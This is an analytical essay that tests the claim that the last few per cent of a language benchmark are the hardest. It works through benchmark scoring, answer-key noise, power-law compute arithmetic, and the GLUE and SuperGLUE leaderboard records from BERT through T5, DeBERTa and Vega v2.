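# Is the last 5% of a language benchmark the hardest? The record from BERT to 2026

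## What the last-5% claim says and how language benchmarks are scored

A language benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to score and compare language models. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more text. The best models usually do poorly on a new benchmark at first. Scores then rise, but they have to stop rising somewhere near the top because the maximum is 100%.

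The last-5% claim is that models will climb most of any benchmark quickly, but that the last few per cent will be far harder, perhaps exponentially harder, than everything before. Many people came to expect this as they watched benchmark scores rise. The claim is informal and has no founding paper, and the people who hold it can mean quite different things by it. If it is right, a model that scores 95% has finished only the easy part of the benchmark, rather than nearly all of the work.

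The idea that the last part of a job is the hardest is older than language models. In a 1985 magazine column, *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, Jon Bentley printed a joke by Tom Cargill of Bell Labs: the first 90% of the code takes 90% of the development time, and the last 10% takes the other 90%. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists it as the *Ninety-Ninety Rule*. A more recent example comes from driverless cars, which Andrej Karpathy worked on for five years at Tesla. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a perfect demonstration drive around Palo Alto in about 2014 had made the technology look very close. A decade later Karpathy still didn't think the work was nearly done, and he called what remained a "march of nines", from 90% reliable to 99% to 99.9% and so on.

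### How researchers score a benchmark

*Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a survey post on natural language processing (NLP), describes a benchmark as one or more datasets of questions, a metric that turns answers into a number, and a way of combining several numbers into one. In a question in the style of the older tests, the model reads two sentences, such as "Every shop on the street had closed by six" and "Anna bought bread there at seven", and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key has one entry for each question, which here would probably be "contradicts".

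Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the key, and the error rate is 100% minus accuracy. They carry the same information, but progress looks very different depending on which one you plot. When a model goes from 90% to 95% accuracy, its accuracy rises by about 6% in relative terms, while its error rate halves. Speech recognition researchers first counted correctly transcribed words and later settled on word error rate, because someone has to fix the errors.

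Guessing inflates accuracy. Random guessing scores 50% on yes/no questions, so a model at 95% has covered only nine-tenths of the distance from chance to a perfect score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a 2025 Apple study by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, corrects for this by subtracting the chance score and dividing by the gap between chance and a perfect score: (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random), where Q is the raw accuracy. A raw 95% becomes 90% on a two-way test and about 93% on a four-way one. The last 5% of raw accuracy is therefore a different share of that gap on different tests, even if the questions are equally hard.

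GLUE and SuperGLUE, collections of English-language tasks from 2018 and 2019, report a mean over their tasks, which hides how much scores differ between tasks. Each task counts equally, however many questions it has. An average of 95% over eight tasks could mean 95% on every task, or 99% on seven and 67% on the eighth. Only in the second case would one task account for most of the missing 5%.

Scores also depend on how the model is prepared for the test. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on examples of the task, often thousands of them, and it changes the model's weights. Google's BERT was tested this way in 2018. In few-shot testing, the researcher puts some solved examples in the prompt before the new question, and the weights stay the same. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this method well known in 2020.

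A score of 95% means different things for a fine-tuned model and a few-shot model. The annotators who wrote SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs like the one about Anna, fell into habits that let models answer many items from the second sentence alone. A model can learn such habits from thousands of training examples, but mostly not from a handful in a prompt. However, a few examples may not show what the annotators meant by "contradicts", so a few-shot model can lose points over a convention it would have followed if the prompt had explained it.

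The human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on the same test. Typically, researchers give a sample of the questions to crowdworkers with brief training, combine their answers, perhaps by majority vote, and mark them against the same key. Careful experts might score much higher, and tired workers who misread the instructions might score lower, so a model that beats the baseline has not necessarily reached any limit. Often there is no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that gave one and 305 that didn't.

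The answer key limits how high a score can meaningfully go, because some of its entries are wrong and others are only one of several defensible answers. For example, Anna may have bought the bread from a market stall, and an annotator who thought of that would have answered "neither". The noise ceiling is the score above which wrong or ambiguous entries prevent a test from distinguishing better models from worse ones. If 3% of the entries are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 97%. If 6% of the questions have two equally good answers and the key lists one of them at random, the expected top score is also 97%.

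Researchers can estimate this ceiling by measuring how often annotators agree with one another, and *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* recommends reporting that figure for this reason. However, the same post cites work by Bowman and Dahl on how a model can pick up clues to the way annotators disagree, and so match the answer key more often than a person would. Such a model can score above the noise ceiling, but the extra points don't mean that it understands more.

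*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. The paper uses the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. If the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The definition excludes human scores because models can pass the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another.

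By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined are saturated, with more saturation among the older ones. I trust the measure's ordering of the benchmarks more than its count of saturated ones.

The index behind the count treats a 1,000-question test as if it had only about 32 questions (the square root), so that a few very large tests don't dominate the analysis. If the top model scores 95% on that test and the fifth scores 93%, the index is about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using all 1,000 questions lowers it to about 0.03. When the researchers made the same change for every benchmark in their set, the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band of saturation.

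### Three versions of the claim

In the time version of the claim, the last points take longer to gain, which can be checked with dated scores alone. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 95% to 98% about as fast as it rose three points at lower scores, the time version is false for that benchmark. A slow finish is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because researchers lose interest in nearly solved tests. Lukas Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, fitted benchmark scores with S-curves, which slow near the top by design, and still expected newer and harder tests to be more informative than nearly solved ones.

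In the resource version of the claim, the last points take far more computing power, data or human labour than earlier ones. Evidence against it would be that an extra unit of compute adds as many points above 95% as it did below. In a stronger version, even halving the error takes a larger multiple of compute near the top than at lower scores. A constant multiple would refute the stronger version but not the first.

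Kevin Kelly, writing about the march of nines on the blog The Technium, considers two cases, one in which each nine takes as much effort as the one before and one in which it takes ten times as much. In the second case, each step takes more effort than all the earlier steps combined. Karpathy takes the milder view: "Every single nine is the same amount of work." In his account of driverless cars, the difficulty is the number of nines, though people often quote the story as evidence that the effort rises steeply near the end.

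In the capability version of the claim, the last points need abilities that models lack. Kelly also holds this version, arguing that nobody reaches the next nine by doing more of the same. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* comes close to it for language models, arguing that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities already visible in small models. If that is right, bigger models should stop making careless mistakes but still fail the questions that need new abilities.

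The capability version would be undercut if a larger or longer-trained model of the same kind got the leftover questions right with no new method. But "new method" is loosely defined, and almost any improvement in training can be described afterward as the missing ability. In a fair test, someone would say in advance which kind of question models will keep getting wrong, and the claim would pass only if models did keep getting it wrong.

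It is reasonable to expect some version of the claim to hold, because language contains many rare patterns that a model encounters later and less often than common ones. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) starts from the observation that speakers constantly produce new expressions, so rare events together make up a significant share of all language. Whether a benchmark reflects this depends on where its questions came from. Annotators who invent examples on request tend to write ordinary ones, so the resulting test may contain hardly any rare patterns.

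One version of the claim can be true while another is false. If a company spends a hundred times as much on its next model and gets the last points within months, the cost version is true and the time version is false. If the last points are slow and expensive to get but come from the same methods as before, the cost and time versions are true and the capability version is false.

### The arithmetic of a power law

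The cost version and the time version are easy to confuse, and a small calculation separates them. Suppose the error rate follows a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always divides the error by a fixed factor:

error = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, a sets the scale, and α determines how fast the error falls. Dividing the error by r takes r^(1/α) times the compute. If α is 0.25, a round number used for illustration, halving the error takes 2^4 = 16 times the compute.

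Cutting error from 10% to 5% takes 16 times the compute and gains five points. Cutting it from 5% to 2.5% takes another factor of 16 and gains 2.5 points. Each point in the second step therefore takes 32 times as much compute as each point in the first, because the second step uses 16 times as much compute for half the gain. On these assumptions, the last-5% claim is plainly true if "hardest" means needing the most compute per point.

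Suppose that effective compute, which is raw computation adjusted upwards for better algorithms, grows fourfold a year. It then grows 16-fold every two years, which is enough to halve the error, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and then 1.25%. Although the error keeps halving at the same pace, progress appears to slow on a chart of accuracy, which rises from 90% to 95%, 97.5% and then 98.75%.

The time version is true here if we measure progress in accuracy points, because the yearly gain keeps shrinking, but not if we measure it in halvings of the error rate. Someone who says that "progress is slowing" on a benchmark at 95% therefore ought to say which measure they mean. For most practical purposes halvings seem the better guide, since each one leaves half as many mistakes for a person who relies on the answers to deal with.

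Nothing in the formula makes the last 5% special, either. Going from 40% error to 20% also takes 16 times the compute. Under a power law, every halving of error multiplies compute by the same factor, and the last few points come after many of these multiplications. The stronger form of the claim about compute would hold only if the curve bent, with α falling near the top.

The pace depends heavily on α and on how fast compute grows. With the same fourfold annual growth, error halves every year if α = 0.5 and every five years if α = 0.1, because each halving then takes 1,024 times the compute. If growth in effective compute dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, error in the example would halve every four years instead of every two. Limited budgets or chip supply could therefore cause a real slowdown even if the questions were no harder than before.

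One of Kelly's guesses about the nines, that ten times the resources cuts error to a tenth, is a power law with α = 1. That takes far less than the example, where the same cut requires 10,000 times the compute. Kelly's other guess, a constant amount of work per nine, means that error falls exponentially with total effort, which is faster than any power law in the long run. But effort is hard to count. If each year of engineering also brings several times more compute, a project can take the same number of years for each nine while the compute needed per nine rises steeply.

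Krajewski and colleagues tested the power law by training models of up to 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and fitting the relation −log(Q) = A / C^α to twelve benchmarks, where Q is accuracy after the correction for guessing. At high accuracy, this nearly matches the formula above because −log(Q) is close to the error rate. When accuracy is 95%, for example, −log(Q) is 0.051 and the error rate is 0.05. At lower accuracy, the relation can produce the slow start and rapid middle of an S-curve. They fitted it on smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average.

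That is good evidence for smooth progress through the middle of a benchmark, but much weaker evidence for the last 5%. Dividing the study's absolute errors by its relative errors gives a rough estimate of the predicted models' scores, and only one of the twelve benchmarks, a science quiz named SciQ, comes out above 90%. A prediction that is off by two points is also tolerable at 75% accuracy but useless at 97%, where only three points remain.

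### What wrong answer keys do to the curve

The calculation so far assumes that 100% is attainable. Krajewski and colleagues assume the same in their main analysis, but they note that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, and they offer a variant with a lower maximum score. The simplest way to allow for a lower maximum is to add a constant to the error formula. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025), a study of low-cost fine-tuning, uses Err(C) = κC^(−β) + E∞, where κ and β correspond to a and α, and E∞ is the error that remains however much compute is used.

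Put a floor of 3% wrong keys under the earlier example, and count the model's own mistakes as a share of the whole test:

| Year | Effective compute | Model's own errors | Measured error | Share of measured error due to the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1× | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| 2 | 16× | 5% | 8% | 38% |
| 4 | 256× | 2.5% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 6 | 4,096× | 1.25% | 4.25% | 71% |

The model improves exactly as steadily as before, but its measured error falls by 38% in the first two years, 31% in the next two, and 23% in the last two. Leaderboard accuracy rises only from 94.5% to 95.75% in those last two years. This looks like the plateau in the mid-nineties that we would expect if the last-5% claim were true. But by year six, about seven in ten of the model's supposed mistakes are errors in the answer key.

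The floor does not change the gains in points, which are five, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, with or without the bad keys. But it makes the check on halvings unreliable, and a careful person would use that check to avoid being misled by the shrinking gains.

Subtracting the floor from the measured errors works only if the floor is known fairly precisely. Suppose an analyst looks at the errors in the table and guesses that 2% of the keys are wrong. The remaining errors are 11%, 6%, 3.5% and 2.25%, and each step removes a smaller share than the one before, so progress seems to be slowing. If the analyst guesses 4% instead, the remaining errors are 9%, 4%, 1.5% and 0.25%, and progress seems to be speeding up. The true pace was constant, and each guess is off by only one percentage point.

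Nor can the curve itself be relied on to reveal the floor.

*Ladder Up, Memory Down* found fitted ceilings close to the maximum score, within the uncertainty of the fit. Those tests may have had few wrong answer keys, or the models may still have scored too far below the maximum for a small error floor to be detectable.

Test size also limits how well a benchmark can distinguish between strong models. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, two models near 96% have to differ by about 1.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, if their results are treated as independent samples. The next halving of the error rate in the table, from 1.25% to 0.625%, would raise the measured score by about 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance on a test of that size.

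## GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and T5 pass the human score, 2018 to 2019

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a collection of nine English-language tasks that became a standard test for language models soon after its release in April 2018. The best score rose from 70.0 to 90.3 in eighteen months, passing a human baseline of 87.1, and then took more than two years to rise another point. At first sight, this slowdown strongly supports the claim that the last 5% of a benchmark is the hardest.

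### Nine tasks and one score

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled *GLUE* from existing datasets. In CoLA, a model judges whether a string of words is acceptable English, and in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In MRPC, QQP and STS-B, it judges whether two sentences, or two questions from Quora, mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, as in the example about Anna's bread. In QNLI, it judges whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question, and in WNLI, it identifies what a pronoun refers to.

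Sam Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, showed some sample questions in a 2019 talk. In one from RTE, the text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the model must decide whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have one, but the text doesn't mention it, so the right answer is no. In *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman gives a WNLI-style question in which the model must decide from the sentence "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry" whether Joan was hungry.

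The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, even though MNLI has 393,000 training examples and WNLI has 634. Most tasks use accuracy, but CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is zero for uninformed guessing. On a test with equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a model that judged 86% of each correctly would score 72. "Shortfall" is therefore a safer term than "error rate" for the distance between a GLUE score and 100.

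### What each model changed

The best baseline in 2018, a network trained on all nine tasks together, scored 70.0. On WNLI, no baseline beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the most common answer. Wang, Singh and colleagues concluded that the methods of the day could not solve GLUE.

Google's BERT came out six months later. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes picking 15% of the word pieces in a large body of books and Wikipedia text, hiding most of them, and training the model to work out the originals from the words on both sides. OpenAI's earlier GPT model could use only the words to the left. The smaller version of BERT otherwise has nearly the same design as GPT, and it averaged 79.6 against GPT's 75.1 on the tasks other than WNLI. Fine-tuning added only one output layer per task and took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's AI hardware. The larger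 version, with 340 million parameters, raised the official GLUE score from 72.8 to 80.5.

XLNet addressed a weakness in the hidden-word method. If "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", BERT predicts each separately, whereas XLNet predicts words one at a time in a shuffled order, so it can use "New" when it predicts "York". Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, compared the two methods using the same text and nearly the same training recipe. XLNet's method raised accuracy from 74.0% to 81.2% on RTE, but only from 87.3% to 88.4% on MNLI, which has far more training examples. The full XLNet was also trained on much more text.

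RoBERTa is mostly BERT with better training. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's hidden-word objective and design, dropped a secondary training task, and used much larger batches and ten times as much text. The model took fewer training steps than BERT but processed about sixteen times as many sequences because its batches were larger. On MNLI's development questions, BERT scored 86.6%. Training on BERT's own text with a better recipe and about three times as many sequences raised this to 89.0%. Adding the extra text gave 89.3%, and training five times longer gave 90.2%. So two-thirds of the improvement came before the researchers added any new text.

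Google's T5 treats every task as turning one piece of text into another. For MNLI, it receives two sentences and produces the word "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and the same model can also translate or summarise. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues trained five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on about a trillion word pieces each. They mixed labelled tasks into the pretraining, then fine-tuned on each GLUE task separately. The largest model scored 90.3, above the previous best of 89.4 from ALBERT, which combined 6 to 17 models for each task.

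### The scores by date

The May 2019 entry below, for a BERT variant nicknamed BigBird, comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). The 2022 entry comes from *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (2023), which describes the model Vega v1.

| Entry | Date | GLUE score | Shortfall from 100 | Months since previous entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
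| Best 2018 baseline | April 2018 | 70.0 | 30.0 | – |
| BERT | October 2018 | 80.5 | 19.5 | 6 |
| BigBird | May 2019 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 7 |
| XLNet | early July 2019 | 88.4 | 11.6 | under 2 |
| RoBERTa | late July 2019 | 88.5 | 11.5 | under 1 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 90.3 | 9.7 | 3 |
| Vega v1 | January 2022 | 91.3 | 8.7 | 26 |

Up to T5, the shortfall halved about every eleven months. At that pace it would have been under two points by January 2022, but it was 8.7. GLUE's record therefore fits the time version of the claim, whether we measure progress in points or in halvings of the shortfall.

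Part of the slowdown probably reflects a loss of interest. Several of GLUE's creators had already launched a harder successor, SuperGLUE, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues wrote in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress. But loss of interest can't be the whole explanation, because companies kept competing on GLUE. Microsoft's DeBERTa model took first place with 90.8 before Vega v1 reached 91.3.

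The fast gains were also uneven, and well over half of the jump in GLUE score from BigBird to XLNet came from one tiny task, WNLI. BigBird scored 65.1% on it, the same as always giving the most common answer. By early July the best WNLI score was 90.4%, after researchers found a way to generate extra training examples and recast the task. WNLI counts for a ninth of the average, so those 25 points added 2.8 points to the GLUE score. Without them, XLNet would have scored about 85.6, below the human baseline.

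### How much the human baseline of 87.1 means

Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Workers who got at least 65% of these right could go on to the test questions. The researchers drew 500 test questions per task (145 for WNLI, whose test set is barely larger than that), collected five answers to each and took the majority vote. The resulting human average was 87.1, which XLNet beat by 1.3 points within weeks.

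Nangia and Bowman called the human score conservative because the crowdworkers were not experts and had little chance to learn what each dataset's labels meant. On CoLA the workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. On QQP the workers matched the answer key 80.4% of the time, and BERT matched it 89.3% of the time. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write brief instructions that fit QQP's labels, while BERT could learn the labelling convention from 364,000 labelled examples.

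This supports the objection that passing briefly trained crowdworkers is not the same as finishing the test. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more broadly that human baselines of this kind are unreliable. To roughly estimate how much the training mattered, we can replace the human score on CoLA with the linguists' score and the human score on QQP with BERT's, which raises the human average to about 88.8. XLNet and RoBERTa no longer pass it, so the July 2019 crossing depended on how little training the workers had. T5 still passes it by a point and a half, which makes the October crossing harder to dismiss.

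However, the objection doesn't support the last-5% claim. It gives a reason to think scores could rise above 87.1, but doesn't show how hard those further gains were. Within about four months of XLNet's 88.4, models had reached 3.2 points above the baseline.

### Where the missing points were

T5 fell 9.7 points short of a perfect GLUE score, and CoLA and QQP account for just over half of that gap. T5 scored well above the crowdworkers on both tasks, and its CoLA score of 71.6 was about level with the linguists' 71.3. Much of the gap was therefore on tasks where careful people also disagreed with the answer key, which is not where the last-5% claim would lead us to expect it.

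The tasks on which T5 still trailed people were much closer to done:

| Task | Crowdworkers | Best before T5 | T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| MNLI, unfamiliar genres | 92.8 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 91.8 | 94.5 |

These gaps are mostly too small to interpret. WNLI has 146 test questions, so T5's deficit there is about two questions. On RTE, T5 was 0.8 points below the human score, which is based on 500 questions and has a margin of error of about two points either way. Microsoft later announced that its T-NLRv5 model had reached human parity on MNLI and RTE, the last two tasks where no model had done so.

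QNLI scores came closer to 100 than those on any other task, but they can mislead because teams had made the task easier. RoBERTa scored 94.7% on the development questions when it judged each question and sentence separately. For the leaderboard, Liu and colleagues followed other teams in comparing each question's candidate sentences with one another and marking just one as the answer. They scored 98.9% on the test questions. Combining several models may also have helped, but they acknowledged that the new format made the task significantly simpler. T5 scored 96.9%, below the previous best of 99.2%.

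### What larger models gained

The five sizes of T5 allow a fairly clean check of whether the last 5% takes the most compute. Every size trained on the same amount of text, so training compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Parameters | GLUE score | Shortfall | Cut in shortfall from previous size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million | 77.4 | 22.6 | – |
| 220 million | 82.7 | 17.3 | 23% |
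| 770 million | 86.4 | 13.6 | 21% |
| 2.8 billion | 88.5 | 11.5 | 15% |
| 11 billion | 90.3 | 9.7 | 16% |

Each step makes the model about three and a half to four times larger, while the gains shrink from 5.3 points to 1.8. The weaker version of the claim, that later points take more effort, therefore holds if we measure effort as compute per point. The proportional cuts also shrink, as the stronger version predicts.

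However, the same pattern would appear if part of the shortfall were out of reach for every model. If that part were six points, the cuts in the rest would be 32%, 33%, 28% and 33%, with hardly any slowdown. Nobody has measured how large that part is for GLUE, and six was chosen because it makes the cuts nearly equal. But the number isn't absurd, given how much of the shortfall comes from CoLA and QQP.

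SST-2 and QNLI are the only tasks on which T5 scored above 95%, and they show the same problem more clearly. Increasing the model from 220 million parameters to 11 billion, a factor of 50, roughly halved the error on both, from 4.8% to 2.5% on SST-2 and from 6.3% to 3.1% on QNLI. The earlier increase from 60 million to 220 million, less than fourfold, had cut those errors by 41% and 35%. But the crowdworkers' majority vote disagreed with 2.2% of the SST-2 answer key, so T5 may have had very little left to gain there, which weakens what otherwise looks like good evidence that the last few percent are harder.

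The later points didn't require ever-larger models either. Vega v1 scored a point higher than T5 with 1.3 billion parameters to T5's 11 billion. Parameter counts don't measure training compute, but this suggests that better methods could replace a good deal of scale.

### Whether the last points needed new abilities

In 2019, WNLI and RTE were the obvious places to look for an ability that models lacked. Nangia and Bowman described tasks like WNLI, which have little training data and no superficial clues, as a serious blind spot for neural networks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept both tasks for SuperGLUE. They reported that the best models scored 86.3% on RTE and 90.4% on WNLI, and predicted that the remaining gaps with human performance would be hard to close.

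About four months later, T5 had closed most of both gaps. Within the T5 family, accuracy rose with model size from 69.9% to 92.8% on RTE and from 69.2% to 94.5% on WNLI. This is close to the fair test of the capability version. The researchers said in advance which questions would stay hard, and a larger model trained in much the same way then got most of them right. The earlier jump on WNLI, from 65% to 90%, did need a new method, but that method was mainly a better way to supply training examples, and it helped with the early gains rather than the last ones.

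Learning from few examples is a better candidate. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5, while people scored 87.1 after seeing 20 per task. The leaderboard couldn't show this weakness because every competitor could use the full training sets.

GLUE's diagnostic set exposed other weaknesses. It has 1,100 sentence pairs that experts wrote to isolate particular features of language, and it is scored so that guessing earns zero. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird", although the second does imply the first. The best baseline in 2018 scored 28, and six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample. By July 2019 the best models had passed the crowdworkers on the main test but had reached only 42 on the diagnostic set. They had improved on double negatives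 but did worse than chance on some sentences with "or", and on sentences where a negation reverses which statement implies the other.

The capability version has its strongest support here, though that support soon weakened. In late 2019 Bowman put T5 ten points behind people on SuperGLUE's version of the diagnostic, but that version has two possible answers instead of three, so the results aren't directly comparable. The examples also came from experts looking for difficult constructions, and Wang, Singh and colleagues had warned that scores on them would not reflect performance in ordinary use. A model could handle these constructions badly and still do well on GLUE's main tasks, where they seldom decide the answer.

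By 2020 Bowman expected researchers to spend more of their time on the rare cases that remain when scores are very high. In *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, Bowman suggested that going from 98.7% to 98.9% would be the new equivalent of going from 70% to 74%. The two steps remove almost the same share of errors, 15% and 13%. To measure such steps, Bowman wanted tests with at least 100,000 questions and human accuracy above 99%. On RTE, which has about 3,000 test questions, a gain of 0.2 points is six more correct answers.

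## SuperGLUE: a fast rise, a slow last point, and three public forecasts

SuperGLUE is a set of eight English-language tasks that several of GLUE's creators released in May 2019 as a harder replacement. The best score climbed about 18 points within five months, to just below the human baseline of 89.8, but the next two points took three years. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, followed the score for much of this time, so we also know which parts of the record surprised them.

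### How the tasks were made harder

Wang and colleagues put out an open call for SuperGLUE tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that the best models of the day could not do but most college-educated English speakers could. They tested the suitable proposals on a BERT-based model and on people, and dropped any that were too easy for the model or too hard for people without long training. The only GLUE tasks they kept were the two hardest, RTE and the pronoun task WNLI, which they recast as WSC.

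Six tasks were new. In BoolQ, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a yes/no question that someone typed into Google, such as whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. In CB, it judges whether a speaker is committed to a claim. Someone who asks "do you think we are setting a trend?" isn't committed to the claim that they are setting one. In COPA, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, for instance whether a shadow fell on the grass because the sun was rising or because someone had cut the grass. In WiC, it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two snippets, such as "board" in "room and board" and "he nailed boards across the windows". In ReCoRD, it fills in a missing name in a sentence about a news article, and in MultiRC, it marks every correct answer to a question about a paragraph.

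Most of SuperGLUE's training sets are small. CB has 250 examples, COPA 400 and WSC 554, and only ReCoRD has more than 10,000. So a model couldn't learn a labelling convention from hundreds of thousands of examples, the way BERT had on GLUE's Quora questions.

The human scores on four tasks came from earlier papers, and the rest came from briefly trained crowdworkers. People scored 100% on COPA and WSC but only 80% on WiC. Their lowest score was on MultiRC, which averages two metrics. One gives credit for each answer option, and the other counts a question only if every option is marked correctly. In one example, Susan's sick friend turns up at her party, and the question is whether the friend recovered. The correct options include "Yes", "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". A reader who leaves out the last one gets no credit on the stricter metric, on which people scored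 51.9%. MultiRC and WiC account for about two-thirds of the ten points that people missed on SuperGLUE.

BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, and 71.5 with extra training on related datasets, a version Wang and colleagues called BERT++. The widest gap with human performance was on WSC, where BERT did slightly worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. Wang and colleagues thought the gaps would be challenging to close, and expected that significant progress would require "substantive innovations in a number of core areas of machine learning", including learning from fewer examples.

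### Eighteen points in five months, two points in three years

The last two entries in the table below come from Google and from the research arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Google's model, described in *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022), has 269 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each piece of text. JD.com's model, Vega v2, has 6 billion parameters. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes its training.

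| Entry | Date | SuperGLUE score | Shortfall from 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT++ | May 2019 | 71.5 | 28.5 |
| RoBERTa | by October 2019 | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 89.3 | 10.7 |
| DeBERTa, single model | 29 December 2020 | 89.9 | 10.1 |
| DeBERTa, several models combined | by 6 January 2021 | 90.3 | 9.7 |
| ERNIE 3.0 (Baidu) | July 2021 | 90.6 | 9.4 |
| ST-MoE-32B | February 2022 | 91.2 | 8.8 |
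| Vega v2 | October 2022 | 91.3 | 8.7 |

Raffel and colleagues report an average of 88.9 for T5, but the task scores in the same paper average 89.3, the figure the leaderboard later showed.

From SuperGLUE's release to T5, models gained a point about every nine days, while the last point, from 90.3 to 91.3, took 21 months. That comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because BERT was already seven months old when SuperGLUE came out, and teams competing on GLUE had spent those months improving on it. In the year after BERT's release in October 2018, scores rose 20 points and the shortfall from 100 halved about every eight months. In the three years after T5, the shortfall fell only from 10.7 to 8.7, a pace at which halving it would take ten years. The time version of the last-5% claim therefore fits SuperGLUE's overall score on either measure, as it did GLUE's.

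The fast part of the rise needed less innovation than Wang and colleagues had expected. Raffel and colleagues measured the effects of different changes using a model of 220 million parameters. Their starting recipe scored 71.4 on the development questions. Training on about thirty times as much text raised this to 73.9, and their other improvements together raised it to 75.6. Enlarging the model to 11 billion parameters then added almost 13 points on the test questions. Sam Bowman gave innovation more credit. He told VentureBeat in January 2021 that the achievement reflected innovations such as self-supervised learning, in which models learn from unlabelled text. Self-supervised learning was on the SuperGLUE team's list of areas needing innovation, but BERT had already used it in 2018.

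### What DeBERTa changed

Microsoft's DeBERTa, the first model to pass the human baseline, refines BERT. In models of this type, each word takes in information from the other words in the text, and a number called an attention weight sets how much it takes from each. BERT represents a word by adding two lists of numbers, one for the word itself and one for its position, and computes the weights from the sum. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two lists separate and calculates each weight by adding three terms. One term compares the two words, and the other two each compare one of the words with the distance between them. This makes it easier for the model to learn, for example, that "deep" and "learning" are more closely connected when they are side by side than when in different sentences.

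The distance between words doesn't always show their roles in a sentence. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both nouns follow "new", but only the store is the subject. DeBERTa therefore adds each word's absolute position just before it predicts the hidden words. For SuperGLUE, Pengcheng He and colleagues also slightly changed the numbers representing the words during fine-tuning and trained the model to give the same answer despite the changes.

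Pengcheng He and colleagues tested DeBERTa's design changes on small models. On RACE, a reading test made from exam questions, DeBERTa scored 71.7%, and a RoBERTa model retrained for comparison scored 66.8%. Removing any one of the three parts they tested lowered the score by 1.4 to 2.4 points. These are useful improvements in how a BERT-style model handles word order, but it is hard to see them as the missing ability that the capability version requires. The researchers didn't present them that way either. They wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at a human level of understanding, since people can apply what they know to a new task with little or no demonstration.

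The version that passed the human baseline had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with T5's 11 billion. Later models also did well without being the largest. Microsoft said its T-NLRv5, which scored 90.9, matched other recent models while using half the parameters and half the pretraining compute. Vega v2, with 6 billion parameters, beat Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion and scored 90.4. Vega v2 still took a month to train on 320 high-end Nvidia chips, so the last points required a lot of compute. But the record doesn't show the steep rise in compute for each point that the cost version of the claim would predict.

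DeBERTa barely beat the human baseline. Its lead was worth about one question on WSC, which has only 146 test questions but counts for an eighth of the average score. About four-fifths of DeBERTa's gain over T5 came from ten more correct answers on COPA and three more on WSC.

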